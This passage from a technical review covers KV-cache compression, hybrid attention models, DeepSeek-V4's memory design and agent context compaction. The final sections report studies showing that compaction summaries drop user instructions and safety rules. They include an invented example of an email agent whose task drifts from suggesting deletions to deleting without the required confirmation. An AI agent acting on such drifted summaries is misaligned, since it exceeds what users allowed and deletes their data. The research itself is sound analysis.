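| RULER questions | 47.9% | 78.9% | 64.3% | 59.5% | 13.4% | 29.0% |

Some benchmarks can reveal little about whether reasoning survives compression, as the column without a chain of thought shows. On GPQA-Diamond, the chain adds only 7.4 points, so a compressor could discard it all and still keep most of the score. On AIME, the chain adds 48.5 points, and SnapKV keeps about two thirds of that gain.

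Even this gain may come more from recall than from reasoning. A finished reasoning chain usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find it again. With most of the intermediate steps gone, it often builds the derivation backwards from the answer. The judge found this backward construction in 94% of SnapKV's unsupported AIME solutions, compared with 58% of the full cache's.

The pattern changed when the compression ran while the model was thinking. On the 30 AIME problems of 2026, the model solved 17 with the full cache and 8 with SnapKV. All 8 SnapKV solutions had sound derivations, but 2 of the 17 full-cache solutions did not. Ai and colleagues present this run as confirming the gap between answers and evidence. It does confirm that compression reduces accuracy, but it gives no sign, in this small sample, that SnapKV's correct answers lack support when the model has to work them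 out itself.

Storing the cache at 2 bits per number did not lower the model's score on AIME, but it lowered its score by 14.6 points on the RULER questions, whose answers depend on particular details in the text. Eight of the ten eviction methods did far worse on RULER, scoring between 28% and 36%. The model scored higher than that without a chain of thought, so these methods had probably damaged its record of the text as well as its reasoning.

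### Training a model to continue from compressed thoughts

Results improve greatly when the model is trained to use its compressed memory. AbridgeKV, which compresses the reasoning chain in blocks of 512 tokens, matched the full cache to within the margin of error without producing longer solutions.

The same model still loses details. Cai and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Denote this intermediate result as Q₇ = 7391" into its AIME solutions, then asked for the number after one to eight more blocks. AbridgeKV returned all four digits in 73% of cases and the full-cache model in 98%. Recall was no worse after eight blocks than after one, since the method never compresses a block twice. The model attended to the right entries as strongly in failed cases as in successful ones, so Cai and colleagues conclude that the entries did not hold enough information. Lack of space is unlikely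 to be the reason, since four digits carry only 13 bits. The model probably never learned to keep arbitrary numbers because solutions in the training data rarely depend on them.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise their reasoning in words. In the training data, a block of reasoning averages 1,150 tokens and its summary 194. After writing a summary, the model can no longer attend to the block. On the 2026 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 72.6% this way, compared with 75.2% without compression. Across five groups of benchmarks, the average loss was 3.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 6.3 points at 8 billion. Reinforcement learning (training on whether the final answers were right) could close the remaining gap.

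The model computes a summary's keys and values while the block it summarizes is still visible, and these carry information that the summary's text omits. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed them from the summaries alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell by 15 points. Good summaries were also hard to obtain. Only 28% of first drafts for the training data passed a quality check, and those that failed often left out formulas or intermediate values. Feedback from a second model raised the pass rate to 92%.

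Tests of LightThinker show how much the accuracy lost to compression depends on the length of the task. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method cut peak token use by 70% and lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by only 1%. Cai and colleagues, who retrained it for their competition problems, measured a loss of 10.5 points. They note that the earlier tests used outputs of at most 10,000 tokens. LightThinker also compresses after every paragraph, about every 53 tokens in their runs, so a long solution goes through hundreds of lossy compressions.

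Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of compression can lose intermediate details irreversibly. Their new version keeps the original text of each step next to a summary, and the model can reopen a step when it needs the details. It matched the uncompressed model's accuracy while reducing peak token use by 69.9%, and a setting that favours quality gained 2.42 points while saving 45%. This is good evidence for reversible memory, but it doesn't show that the summaries would be enough on their own.

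### Reasoning over compressed documents

In most of these studies the problem statement stays uncompressed, so the model can always return to the original premises. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, remove that safety net. Their system, LycheeMemory, answers questions that require combining facts from different passages, and it works in four steps:

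1. A compressor turns each chunk of 4,096 tokens into a smaller set of vectors, without seeing the question.
2. Once the question is known, a gate goes through the compressed chunks in order and skips those that look irrelevant.
3. For each remaining chunk, a reasoner reads the vectors and updates a short set of notes in plain text.
4. The reasoner answers from the notes.

Reinforcement learning trains the compressor and the reasoner together, so the compressor learns to keep the information that leads to correct answers. The best variants reached 82% on multi-hop questions, and the system handled texts of up to 1.75 million tokens after training on texts of 7,000 tokens.

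This is the clearest case of successful reasoning from compressed premises. In the paper's analysis of failures, only 17% are inventions caused by compression. Another 35% come from a mismatch between the order of the facts and the order of reading, apparently because the relevance of a skipped chunk can become clear only in a later one. But the compressed store grows with the text, and such questions usually need only a few facts about named people or places. A ledger in which any of a thousand amounts might matter would be a much harder test.

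*Thinking as Compression* (2026) reports even better results, but they are weaker evidence for the claim. One model reads the whole text together with the question and writes a condensed chain of thought. A second model answers from this chain alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap with the correct answers rose from 55.6 with the full text to 70.1 with a chain a quarter as long, and was still 70.0 with a chain an eighth as long.

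Here most of the reasoning happens before the compression. The first model can find and connect the facts while it still has the full text, and the rules only forbid shortcuts such as stating the answer outright. That model also trained on 3,000 examples from the same four benchmarks, while the model that answered from the full text did not. The gain is also not universal, since with Qwen3-8B the quarter-length chains lowered the score on Natural Questions from 60.4 to 52.5.

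### How errors compound

A chain of reasoning is more likely to fail than a single lookup because every premise has to be recalled correctly. As in needle tests that ask for several items, the success rates multiply if failures are independent. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, ten lookups all succeed 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. For all ten to succeed 90% of the time, each must succeed about 99% of the time.

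Several things can protect a chain:

| Assumption about the ten lookups | Probability that the chain has all its premises |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 60% |
| The model notices half of the failures and recomputes those results correctly | 78% |
| The text states every premise twice, and each copy is readable 95% of the time | 98% |
| All ten premises survive or disappear together | 95% |

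Mathematics offers much of this protection. A solution restates its key results, a model can derive a lost result again from the problem statement, and a final check may catch a mistake. A second model can also help. With room for only 64 cache entries, *KV-Rescue* (2026) recovers 87% of the lost accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by alternating steps from two models with complementary views of the context.

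The AbridgeKV results fit this account. If a typical solution needed ten arbitrary numbers from compressed blocks and recalled each at the 73% rate of the planted values, it would have all ten only 4% of the time, and accuracy could not match that of the full cache. The solutions were no longer than usual, so recomputation is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The numbers a solution uses must therefore be easier to recover than the planted values. When the model reused a number from the previous block, it gave the later digits a probability of 0.99. With that block's entries removed, the probability was still about 0.69, so much of the information was available elsewhere.

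Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, show how much redundancy matters by testing compression methods on two kinds of arithmetic task. In one, the prompt contains 50 worked examples of the same kind of problem. In the other, the model writes about 4,000 tokens of solutions, and the methods compress this output as it grows. The two tests use slightly different Llama models, both with 8 billion parameters.

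| Cache kept | Method | 50 worked examples (full cache: 82.4%) | Long output (full cache: 46.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | StreamingLLM | 80.4% | 39.5% |
| 40% | H2O | 78.3% | 32.7% |
| 30% | StreamingLLM | 78.4% | 14.8% |
| 30% | H2O | 79.3% | 19.8% |

Losing most of the 50 examples does little harm because any few of them show the method, but losing parts of a long output does far more damage. Arithmetic also becomes sensitive to compression when the prompt contains only a few examples. When the share of the cache kept dropped from 30% to 10%, accuracy fell from about 50% to 5% with one example and from 75% to 50% with eight. Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of alternative examples. Keeping only 10% of a short prompt's cache also leaves very few entries, so the model may have lost part of the question.

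In the same study, compression lowered scores on world knowledge and common-sense questions much less. Worked examples add only 6 points to the model's score on world knowledge, compared with 50 points on arithmetic, so the prompt contained little useful information for compression to remove.

Recursive tasks are more vulnerable to compression because the model must return to each suspended step with the right values. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* cites a test by the developers of TriAttention in which R-KV's accuracy on such tasks fell from 61% to 31% at a depth of around 16. Independent errors would lower accuracy gradually with depth, so the sudden drop suggests that the cache no longer had room for all the suspended steps.

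### Where the claim holds

The claim that reasoning survives compression holds best for competition mathematics, when the problem statement stays exact and the model has trained with its compressed memory. It also holds for questions that need a few prominent facts, if the system knows the question when it goes through the compressed text. Performance on general-knowledge questions survives too, but these questions barely test the memory.

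Reasoning fails when an untrained model loses most of its cache during a long derivation, and when the answer depends on details that the text gives only once. Answer length, which Colaco and Lahjouji emphasise, is a poor guide to whether reasoning will survive. For example, Anna's alarm code is no longer than her door code, but it depends on two separate passages.

These benchmarks rarely record how many premises a solution takes from the compressed part, which is the largest remaining confound. Two methods with equal accuracy may differ greatly in how much they retain, because some problem sets let the model restate or rederive what it has lost. Most of the controlled results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In Kontonis and colleagues' results, the gap narrows as models grow, which suggests that larger models handle compression better, but their comparison stops at 32 billion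 parameters.

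## How do current models combine compressed and exact memory?

Several leading open models are hybrids. Most of their layers use a recurrent state or a sliding window, and the rest can read individual cache entries from far back in the text. DeepSeek's 2026 models instead compress the cache, which still grows with the text, and search it for the few entries relevant to each new token.

### Why a few layers are enough

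Looking up a fact takes a local step and a distant step. Suppose a long text contains "the door code is 5820" and ends, many pages later, with "the door code is". A layer must first combine "5820" with the words just before it, so that the key stored at that position can match a query about a door code. Those words are only a few tokens away, so a sliding window or a recurrent state can handle this step. Only matching the new query to the old key requires access to a distant entry. The copying transformer that Jelassi and colleagues constructed splits these two steps between its two layers.

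The cache of one full-attention layer is also more than large enough to hold the text. In the smallest Llama 3 model, each layer caches 4,096 bytes per token, or about 32,800 bits, while identifying a token takes only about 17 bits. The other 31 layers' caches may help with other tasks, but a single lookup does not need them.

Even in ordinary transformers, only a few attention heads retrieve exact text from the context. In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and tracked each head while the model copied the sentence out. They counted how often each head attended most strongly to the token the model was about to copy. Fewer than 5% of the heads did so regularly, and the researchers named them retrieval heads. When the researchers switched these heads off, the models still wrote fluently but got the hidden sentence wrong. Switching off other heads at random did little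 harm.

Chained lookups are harder for a hybrid. If the alarm code is the door code plus seven, the model has to find the sentence about the alarm before it can look for the door code. In a single pass through the network, the second lookup therefore has to happen in a later full-attention layer. A 48-layer model has twelve full-attention layers if they make up one layer in four, but only six if they make up one in eight. Writing out the intermediate result eases this limit, because each new token passes through all the layers again.

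### Choosing the ratio

The size of a hybrid model's cache depends mostly on the ratio of other layers to full-attention layers. At 3:1 the model keeps a quarter of the original cache, at 7:1 an eighth, and at 24:1 4%. Because a 3:1 ratio already saves 75% of the cache, removing the last few full-attention layers saves little more.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers affects language modelling and recall. Wang and colleagues trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. Each hybrid combined full attention with one of six kinds of recurrent layer, at ratios from 24:1 to 3:1, and was compared with purely recurrent models and ordinary transformers. Language modelling performance hardly changed with the ratio, but recall improved markedly as the share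 of full-attention layers rose. To match a transformer's recall, Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers per full-attention layer.

Choosing by short benchmarks would have led to a different ratio. Among the smaller Gated DeltaNet models, the one with the best average on six such benchmarks had no full-attention layers and scored 44.2%, compared with 44.4% for the transformer. For RetNet, an older recurrent layer that forgets at a constant rate, the best ratio was 24:1. Wang and colleagues note that developers often choose the ratio by minimising loss, which mainly reflects performance on short texts.

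The study also found that the recurrent layer that performs best on its own does not necessarily make the best hybrid. It recommends Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2, in which one gate controls both how much the layer forgets and how strongly it writes. This makes sense if the full-attention layers handle exact lookups, because the recurrent layers then don't need to be the best at recall.

### Hybrids in use

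| Model | Year | Most layers | Other layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 2024 | Mamba | full attention | 7:1 |
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | linear attention with constant forgetting | full attention | about 7:1 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | sliding window | full attention | 5:1 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention | full attention | 3:1 |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | full attention | 3:1 |

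Moonshot AI compared Kimi Linear, its 3:1 hybrid, with a full-attention model of the same size and training. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 84.3 on RULER and the full-attention model 81.3, although the hybrid's cache was about a quarter as large. A 3:1 hybrid therefore need not lose recall. The three-point gain could come from differences in how the two models encode positions, so it doesn't show that recurrent layers recall better.

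In an outside test, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*) examined two newer hybrids: Google's Gemma-4-31B, which has sliding windows, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B, which has Gated DeltaNet layers. Both answered every question correctly on RULER's needle-in-a-haystack test with UUIDs, at moderate lengths of 4,000 to 22,000 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto's much smaller recurrent models failed this kind of test, while a softmax model of the same size as theirs had some success, so access to individual entries evidently matters.

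MiniMax, another Chinese developer, abandoned its hybrid design in October 2025, when it released MiniMax-M2 with full attention in every layer. The company's engineers said that their hybrids had matched full attention on their initial benchmarks, but that larger versions were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. They also found that the software for linear attention was immature, for example in its support for reusing the stored memory of a prompt that many requests share.

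If chained lookups need several full-attention layers, we would expect the weakness in multi-step reasoning, but it is not equally strong evidence against all hybrids. MiniMax-01 had a smaller share of full-attention layers than Kimi Linear, and its linear layers forgot at a constant rate, while Kimi Linear's Kimi Delta Attention layers adjust how much they forget based on the text.

Even a few full-attention layers have to load a lot of data when the text is very long. Ho and colleagues calculate that after a million tokens of context, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 has to load 15 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes, even at 8 bits per number. The model has three other layers for each full-attention layer, and with full attention throughout it would need to load about 60 gigabytes.

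Ho and colleagues' own remedy has the model select what to read. They divide the text into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens, and the model specifies in its written reasoning whether to read the whole text, particular chunks or only its own notes. The system then skips the rest of the cache without deleting it. Over 15 tasks, this cut the number of cache entries read by 46% for Gemma and 20% for Qwen, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 points respectively. On the haystack of UUIDs, Gemma still scored 99.0% and Qwen 96.4%. The averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Ho and colleagues left out six further sources on which it lost accuracy or read more than usual.

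### DeepSeek-V4, step by step

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Both accept up to a million tokens. In the design that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out, no layer keeps an uncompressed record of distant text. Apart from the first two, the layers alternate between a sparse type, which compresses lightly and reads only selected entries, and a dense type, which compresses heavily and reads everything. To process a new token, the Pro model works as follows:

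1. A sparse layer has already pooled every four earlier tokens into one cache entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value.
2. In the same way, it has made a shorter key of 128 numbers for each entry.
3. A small component called the indexer computes 64 short queries from the new token and uses them to score every entry.
4. The layer selects the 1,024 entries with the highest scores (512 in Flash) and applies softmax attention to them.
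5. A dense layer pools every 128 tokens into one entry, has no indexer, and attends to all of its entries.
6. Both types also attend to the last 128 tokens, which they keep unpooled.

The pooled entry is a weighted average of the tokens in the group, and the layer computes the weights from the tokens themselves:

eᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ, where sⱼ = exp(zⱼ + bⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ + bₗ)

Here cⱼ is the content of token j, zⱼ is a list of scores computed from the same token, and bⱼ is a learned adjustment for the token's place in the group. Again, ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate, and the exponentials also apply to each coordinate separately. A token can therefore dominate some coordinates of the entry and contribute almost nothing to others.

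Suppose two tokens have the contents (8, 2) and (4, 6). With equal weights, the pooled entry is (6, 4), which resembles neither. If the first token instead gets 90% of the weight in the first coordinate and the second token gets 90% in the second, the pooled entry is (7.6, 5.6), and each coordinate is close to one token's value.

In the dense layers, j runs over the 128 tokens of the group. In the sparse layers, it runs over eight tokens: the group's own four and the four before them. Each set of four has its own projections. Every token contributes to two neighbouring entries, but the cache still has only one entry per four tokens. The overlap should help with a long number that is split across two groups.

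The indexer's score for entry s is

Iₛ = Σₕ wₕ · max(0, qₕ·kₛ)

where kₛ is the entry's short key, the qₕ are the 64 queries, and the wₕ are weights that depend on the new token. The score has no exponential and no values to average, and the model computes it at 4-bit precision, so it costs much less than full attention. The indexer still has to go through every entry, however.

| Part of the cache in the Pro model | Tokens per entry | Entries after a million tokens | Entries read for a new token |
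|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse layer | 4 | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| Dense layer | 128 | about 7,800 | about 7,800 |
| Window in either type | 1 | 128 | 128 |

With most numbers stored at 8 bits, the whole cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads per layer. For a model with Pro's 61 layers, that is roughly 5 gigabytes per million tokens instead of 250.

### What pooling and selection can lose

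DeepSeek-V4's cache grows in proportion to the text, so the limit on fixed-size memories does not apply to it. Each entry is still lossy, even though it has enough space for the exact text of its group. An entry takes up about 4,600 bits, while a group of four tokens from the model's vocabulary carries at most 68 bits, and a group of 128 tokens, as in the dense layers, at most about 2,200.

Learned pooling uses this capacity inefficiently. The soft tokens of Li and colleagues, which rely on a similar kind of averaging, lost many UUIDs at only 16 tokens per vector. DeepSeek's dense layers pool 128 tokens per vector, so presumably they supply the gist of the text and the sparse layers handle exact recall.

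Selecting entries can improve recall because the softmax then divides its weight among fewer of them. By the score dilution formula, an entry that scores ten points above all the others gets 8% of the weight when there are 250,000 others and 96% when there are 1,024. The indexer only has to rank the right entry among the top 1,024, which is easier than giving it most of the weight. The benefit is smaller in practice because the other selected entries are the ones most similar to the right one. If the indexer misses the right entry, the layer cannot read it for the current token, but the indexer can still select it for a later token.

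DeepSeek reports a recall rate of 99.7% for the indexer, which means that the indexer still selects 99.7% of the same entries when it stores its scores at lower precision. This figure does not measure how well the model recalls facts.

### How well DeepSeek-V4 retrieves

DeepSeek tested its models with contexts of up to a million tokens on OpenAI's MRCR and on CorpusQA, a set of questions about large collections of documents. DeepSeek itself ran the tests on the two competing models in the table.

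| Model | Reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | high | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 83.3 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |

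Written reasoning raised the Pro model's MRCR score from 44.7 to 83.3, although the model compresses the conversation in the same way with or without it. Most of what the model failed to reproduce without reasoning must therefore have been in the cache. Bansal and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence by freezing a cache and improving only the queries.

The scores also depend heavily on length. DeepSeek says retrieval is highly stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines beyond that. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a release-day article, accuracy with eight similar requests stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and is 0.59 at a million. The 83.5 in the table is probably an average over conversations of many lengths, which would explain why it is so much higher than the million-token score. At the longest lengths, the best closed models now score above 96% on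 what is probably the same test.

Indexer errors are a plausible cause of the decline, because the indexer must select 1,024 entries from about 2,000 at 8,000 tokens, but from 250,000 at a million. Limited training on very long texts is another plausible cause, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two. Pooling alone cannot explain the decline, because it combines four tokens into the same kind of entry whatever the length of the text.

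On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, the untuned Pro model scored 51.5 and Flash 44.7. DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects entries but does not pool neighbouring tokens, scored 40.2. The newer Pro and Flash models also had better training data, so the comparison shows only that pooling does not prevent good results on such questions.

### What DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed

DeepSeek deployed a successor in September 2026. Its design, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), pools fewer tokens but shares a cache across many layers.

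| Layers | Tokens per entry | Caches | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | window only | none | 0 |
| 3–20 | 2 | three, each shared by six layers | 1.5 |
| 21–40 | 1 | one, shared by all twenty layers | 1 |

The model stores 2.5 entries per token in total. Each entry takes 256 bytes for 512 numbers at 4 bits each, plus 32 bytes for scaling factors. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes, which covers 128 numbers at 4 bits each and their scaling factors. That makes 356 bytes per entry and 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take 0.89 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs about four times as much, and the smallest Llama 3 model needs 131 gigabytes. This figure excludes the sliding windows, which stay the same size however long the text is.

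With this change, each token again has its own entry in the upper half of the network, so a query can tell neighbouring tokens apart. The loss now comes from sharing one set of keys and values across twenty layers and storing them at lower precision, though each layer still computes its own queries. If a few layers with access to distant tokens are enough for exact recall, a few distinct caches may be enough too.

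DeepSeek trained the model to work with the 4-bit storage and reports a marginal loss. It kept the windows at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

The entries in the upper half's shared cache also come from the output of layer 20, so the model can skip the upper twenty layers for all but the last 128 tokens of a prompt. This roughly halves the computation needed to process the prompt.

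Selection has become more hierarchical. For each token, the first of the upper twenty layers scores every entry in the shared cache, selects 512 for itself, and sets aside up to 16,384 candidates. Four later layers each select 512 from these candidates, and the remaining upper layers reuse the most recent selection. At a million tokens, the candidates cover 1.6% of the text. If the first layer leaves out a needed passage, no later layer can retrieve it from the shared cache for that token, though the lower half of the model makes its own selections and may still find it.

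DeepSeek found no systematic decline in its own tests, but it warns that selection errors could still reduce performance in untested cases and plans more stress tests of long-context retrieval. It gives the same warning about another shortcut, which the model uses when the window of an earlier conversation is no longer in storage. The model then rebuilds the window approximately from the last 128 tokens instead of going back far enough to restore it exactly.

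The published scores provide little evidence about exact recall. On LongBench-V2, the untuned V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, about the same as V4-Flash and well below V4-Pro. The main comparison of V4.1-Flash with competing models covers reasoning, programming, security, office and visual tasks, but includes no needle test. A model could do well on all of these tasks and still sometimes miss a detail that appears in only one passage.

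### A memory that can be expanded

DeepSeek's caches grow in proportion to the text, while recurrent states stay the same size. *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026) proposes a memory that can follow any growth schedule between these two. Each row of the memory holds a key and a value, and the developer sets the maximum number of rows for each text length.

Recent tokens stay in an ordinary window. When a block of 256 tokens leaves it, the layer compares each token's key with the keys of the existing rows. If the schedule allows new rows, the tokens least similar to the existing rows each get a new one. The layer adds each remaining token to the row with the most similar key, and a learned gate sets the strength of the addition. Softmax attention then reads the rows and the window together.

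Before each read, the layer rescales every value to the length it had when its row was new. Without this correction, values that partly cancel would leave a row with little influence. In a small model with 256 rows, removing the correction cut the score for recalling a number hidden in a 4,000-token essay from 88.8% to 14.4%.

Unlike a recurrent state, this memory can keep an unusual item separate, at least for a while. The door code would probably get its own row if its key is unlike the other keys. In a list of a thousand similar codes, many would end up sharing rows, and the model could no longer tell them apart.

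The table shows results for models with 350 million parameters, trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. The expandable memory has 16√N rows after N tokens. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, and the hybrid alternates full attention with sliding windows.

| Memory | Number in an essay, 8K | 16K | 32K | UUID in an essay, 8K | 16K | 32K | All RULER tasks, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
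| Window only | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| RWKV-7 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| Key-Value Means, 256 rows | 75.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 33.2 |
| Key-Value Means, 16√N rows | 97.2 | 71.0 | 17.0 | 95.0 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Hybrid, 1:1 | 99.4 | 52.0 | 23.6 | 60.4 | 37.2 | 9.6 | 41.6 |
| Full attention | 99.8 | 45.2 | 20.8 | 72.2 | 37.6 | 5.8 | 47.2 |

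Letting the memory grow makes a large difference. With a memory of 256 rows, the model found only 2.4% of the numbers hidden in 32,000 tokens of essays, but 98.8% when the filler was repeated text. Repeated sentences are written to the same rows each time, while new text alters all of them.

The expandable memory also beats full attention on UUIDs at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Full attention still had every token in its cache but failed because the texts were longer than any in its training, so the result doesn't show that compression improves memory. How a model encodes positions matters a great deal beyond the training length. A version of the hybrid without position encoding in its full-attention layers found 99.0% of the numbers at 16,000 tokens and none at 32,000. On the full set of RULER tasks at 4,000 tokens, well within the training length, full attention leads the expandable memory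 by almost nine points.

Because the number of rows grows with the square root of the text's length, the memory gets coarser as the text gets longer. It has one row for about every six tokens at 8,000 tokens, and one for every 62 at a million. If the number of separate facts grows in proportion to the text, the memory eventually runs out of room, though much later than a fixed-size one. In exchange, attention is faster when generating text. At 32,768 tokens, Goldstein and colleagues measured it as 7.9 times as fast as full attention with 16√N rows, and 29.8 times as fast with 256 rows.

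## What do deployed agents lose when they summarise their own history?

An agent that works for hours fills its context mainly with file contents and tool results. Most agent products then compact the context, usually by having the model write a summary. A larger context window only delays the first summary. Like a recurrent state, the summary has a roughly fixed size, and the model writes it before it is clear which details later steps will need.

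### How compaction works in products

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The service counts the tokens in the conversation and acts when they pass a threshold, by default 150,000.
2. Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The service stores the summary in a special block and continues the response from there.
4. On later requests, it drops every message before that block.

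The default prompt instructs the model to write a summary that lets it continue the task, and to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention rules set by the user. Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default completely. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer form in which the application chooses when to compact and can keep the most recent turns word for word.

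Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, re-reads up to five recently modified files after compaction, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. Rules in the project's main instruction file survive because the program reloads that file. Rules in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain files, are summarised with everything else. Docker's agent compacts when the context window is 90% full.

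When it compacts a conversation, OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes documentation saying that all user messages stay verbatim, while a single encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results. The current guide says only that the new context can include some retained items. If user messages stay verbatim, compaction can remove a rule that the agent read in a policy document but not one that the user typed.

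When the conversation grows long again, the next summary covers the previous summary and the turns since then. The original turns are gone from the context, so the model can't restore what the first summary left out. An invented example shows how an instruction can fade:

| Stage | What the model can read |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Suggest emails I can delete, but don't delete any until I confirm. Keep everything about order 5820." |
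| First summary | "Goal: clean up the inbox. Found 140 promotional emails to delete. User wants to confirm and to keep order emails." |
| Second summary | "Goal: delete promotional emails. 140 found, 60 still to review. Next step: finish the clean-up." |

An agent that repeatedly summarises its own history can lose details such as an order number, and then the requirement to ask for confirmation. By the second summary, its task can have changed from suggesting deletions to making them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives a similar example: a summary records that a drug works against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how well it works against each.

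*CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summarising summaries. Each compaction covers only the turns since the previous one and discards earlier compactions. This prevents gradual distortion, but older content is eventually lost completely. User instructions stay in full for two compaction windows, and after two compactions the agent has no direct information about them.

### How many instructions survive one summary

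Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often summaries keep side constraints, which are instructions about how an agent should do its task, such as a request to see every draft before the agent sends it. They wrote 15 of these and added each to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings. A model then summarised each history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the instruction, allowing paraphrases. A person who judged 50 of the same summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with it on all 50.

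The histories contained about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The table compares Anthropic's default prompt with the Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses. The Pi prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

| Model writing the summary | Prompt | Tool-using agent | Research task | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
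| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, but this includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The average for the table alone is 23%. It is 9% for the three open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, so the 17% average is a poor guide to any particular product. No Claude model wrote any of these summaries.

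The chat setting is also artificial, because each history joins about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. The 100,000-token research histories are unbroken sessions, but the open models lost most instructions there too. In a further test with 126 naturally occurring constraints from software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

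The summaries have enough room to keep these instructions. A typical summary in this study has several hundred tokens, and an instruction needs perhaps a dozen. But summaries hardly get longer as the history grows. For tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt wrote 672 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 857 about a 100,000-token one. More material has to fit in about the same space, and an instruction that no recent step has used looks unimportant. In tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%.

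Retention also depends on an instruction's position. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. In the chat setting, explicitly asking for every lasting constraint raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, but both models still left out most constraints.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 developer-written agent configurations from public code repositories and had four models shorten them. The prompt told the models to keep every safety rule and procedural command word for word. For Sonnet 4.6, the researchers used Claude Code's compaction command.

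| Model | Safety rules kept at half length | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 39% | 24% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 26% | 17% |

A program counted a rule as kept if its key words appeared in the output. Human checkers judged that 28% of the rules it counted as kept were weaker than the original, usually because a qualifier was missing. On the other hand, the researchers cut every output at the token limit before scoring it, so a model that exceeded the limit lost the end of its output. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, since its limitations section gives 19% to 42% for one round at half length.

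When summarising to half length, Sonnet kept 83% of the procedural commands but only 53% of the safety rules, although the prompt asked for both. This may be because safety rules often describe something that has not happened rather than a step of the work. The test does not show how many rules Claude Code users lose from their main instruction file, because the program reloads that file after compaction. It is more relevant to rules that exist only in the conversation.

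### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

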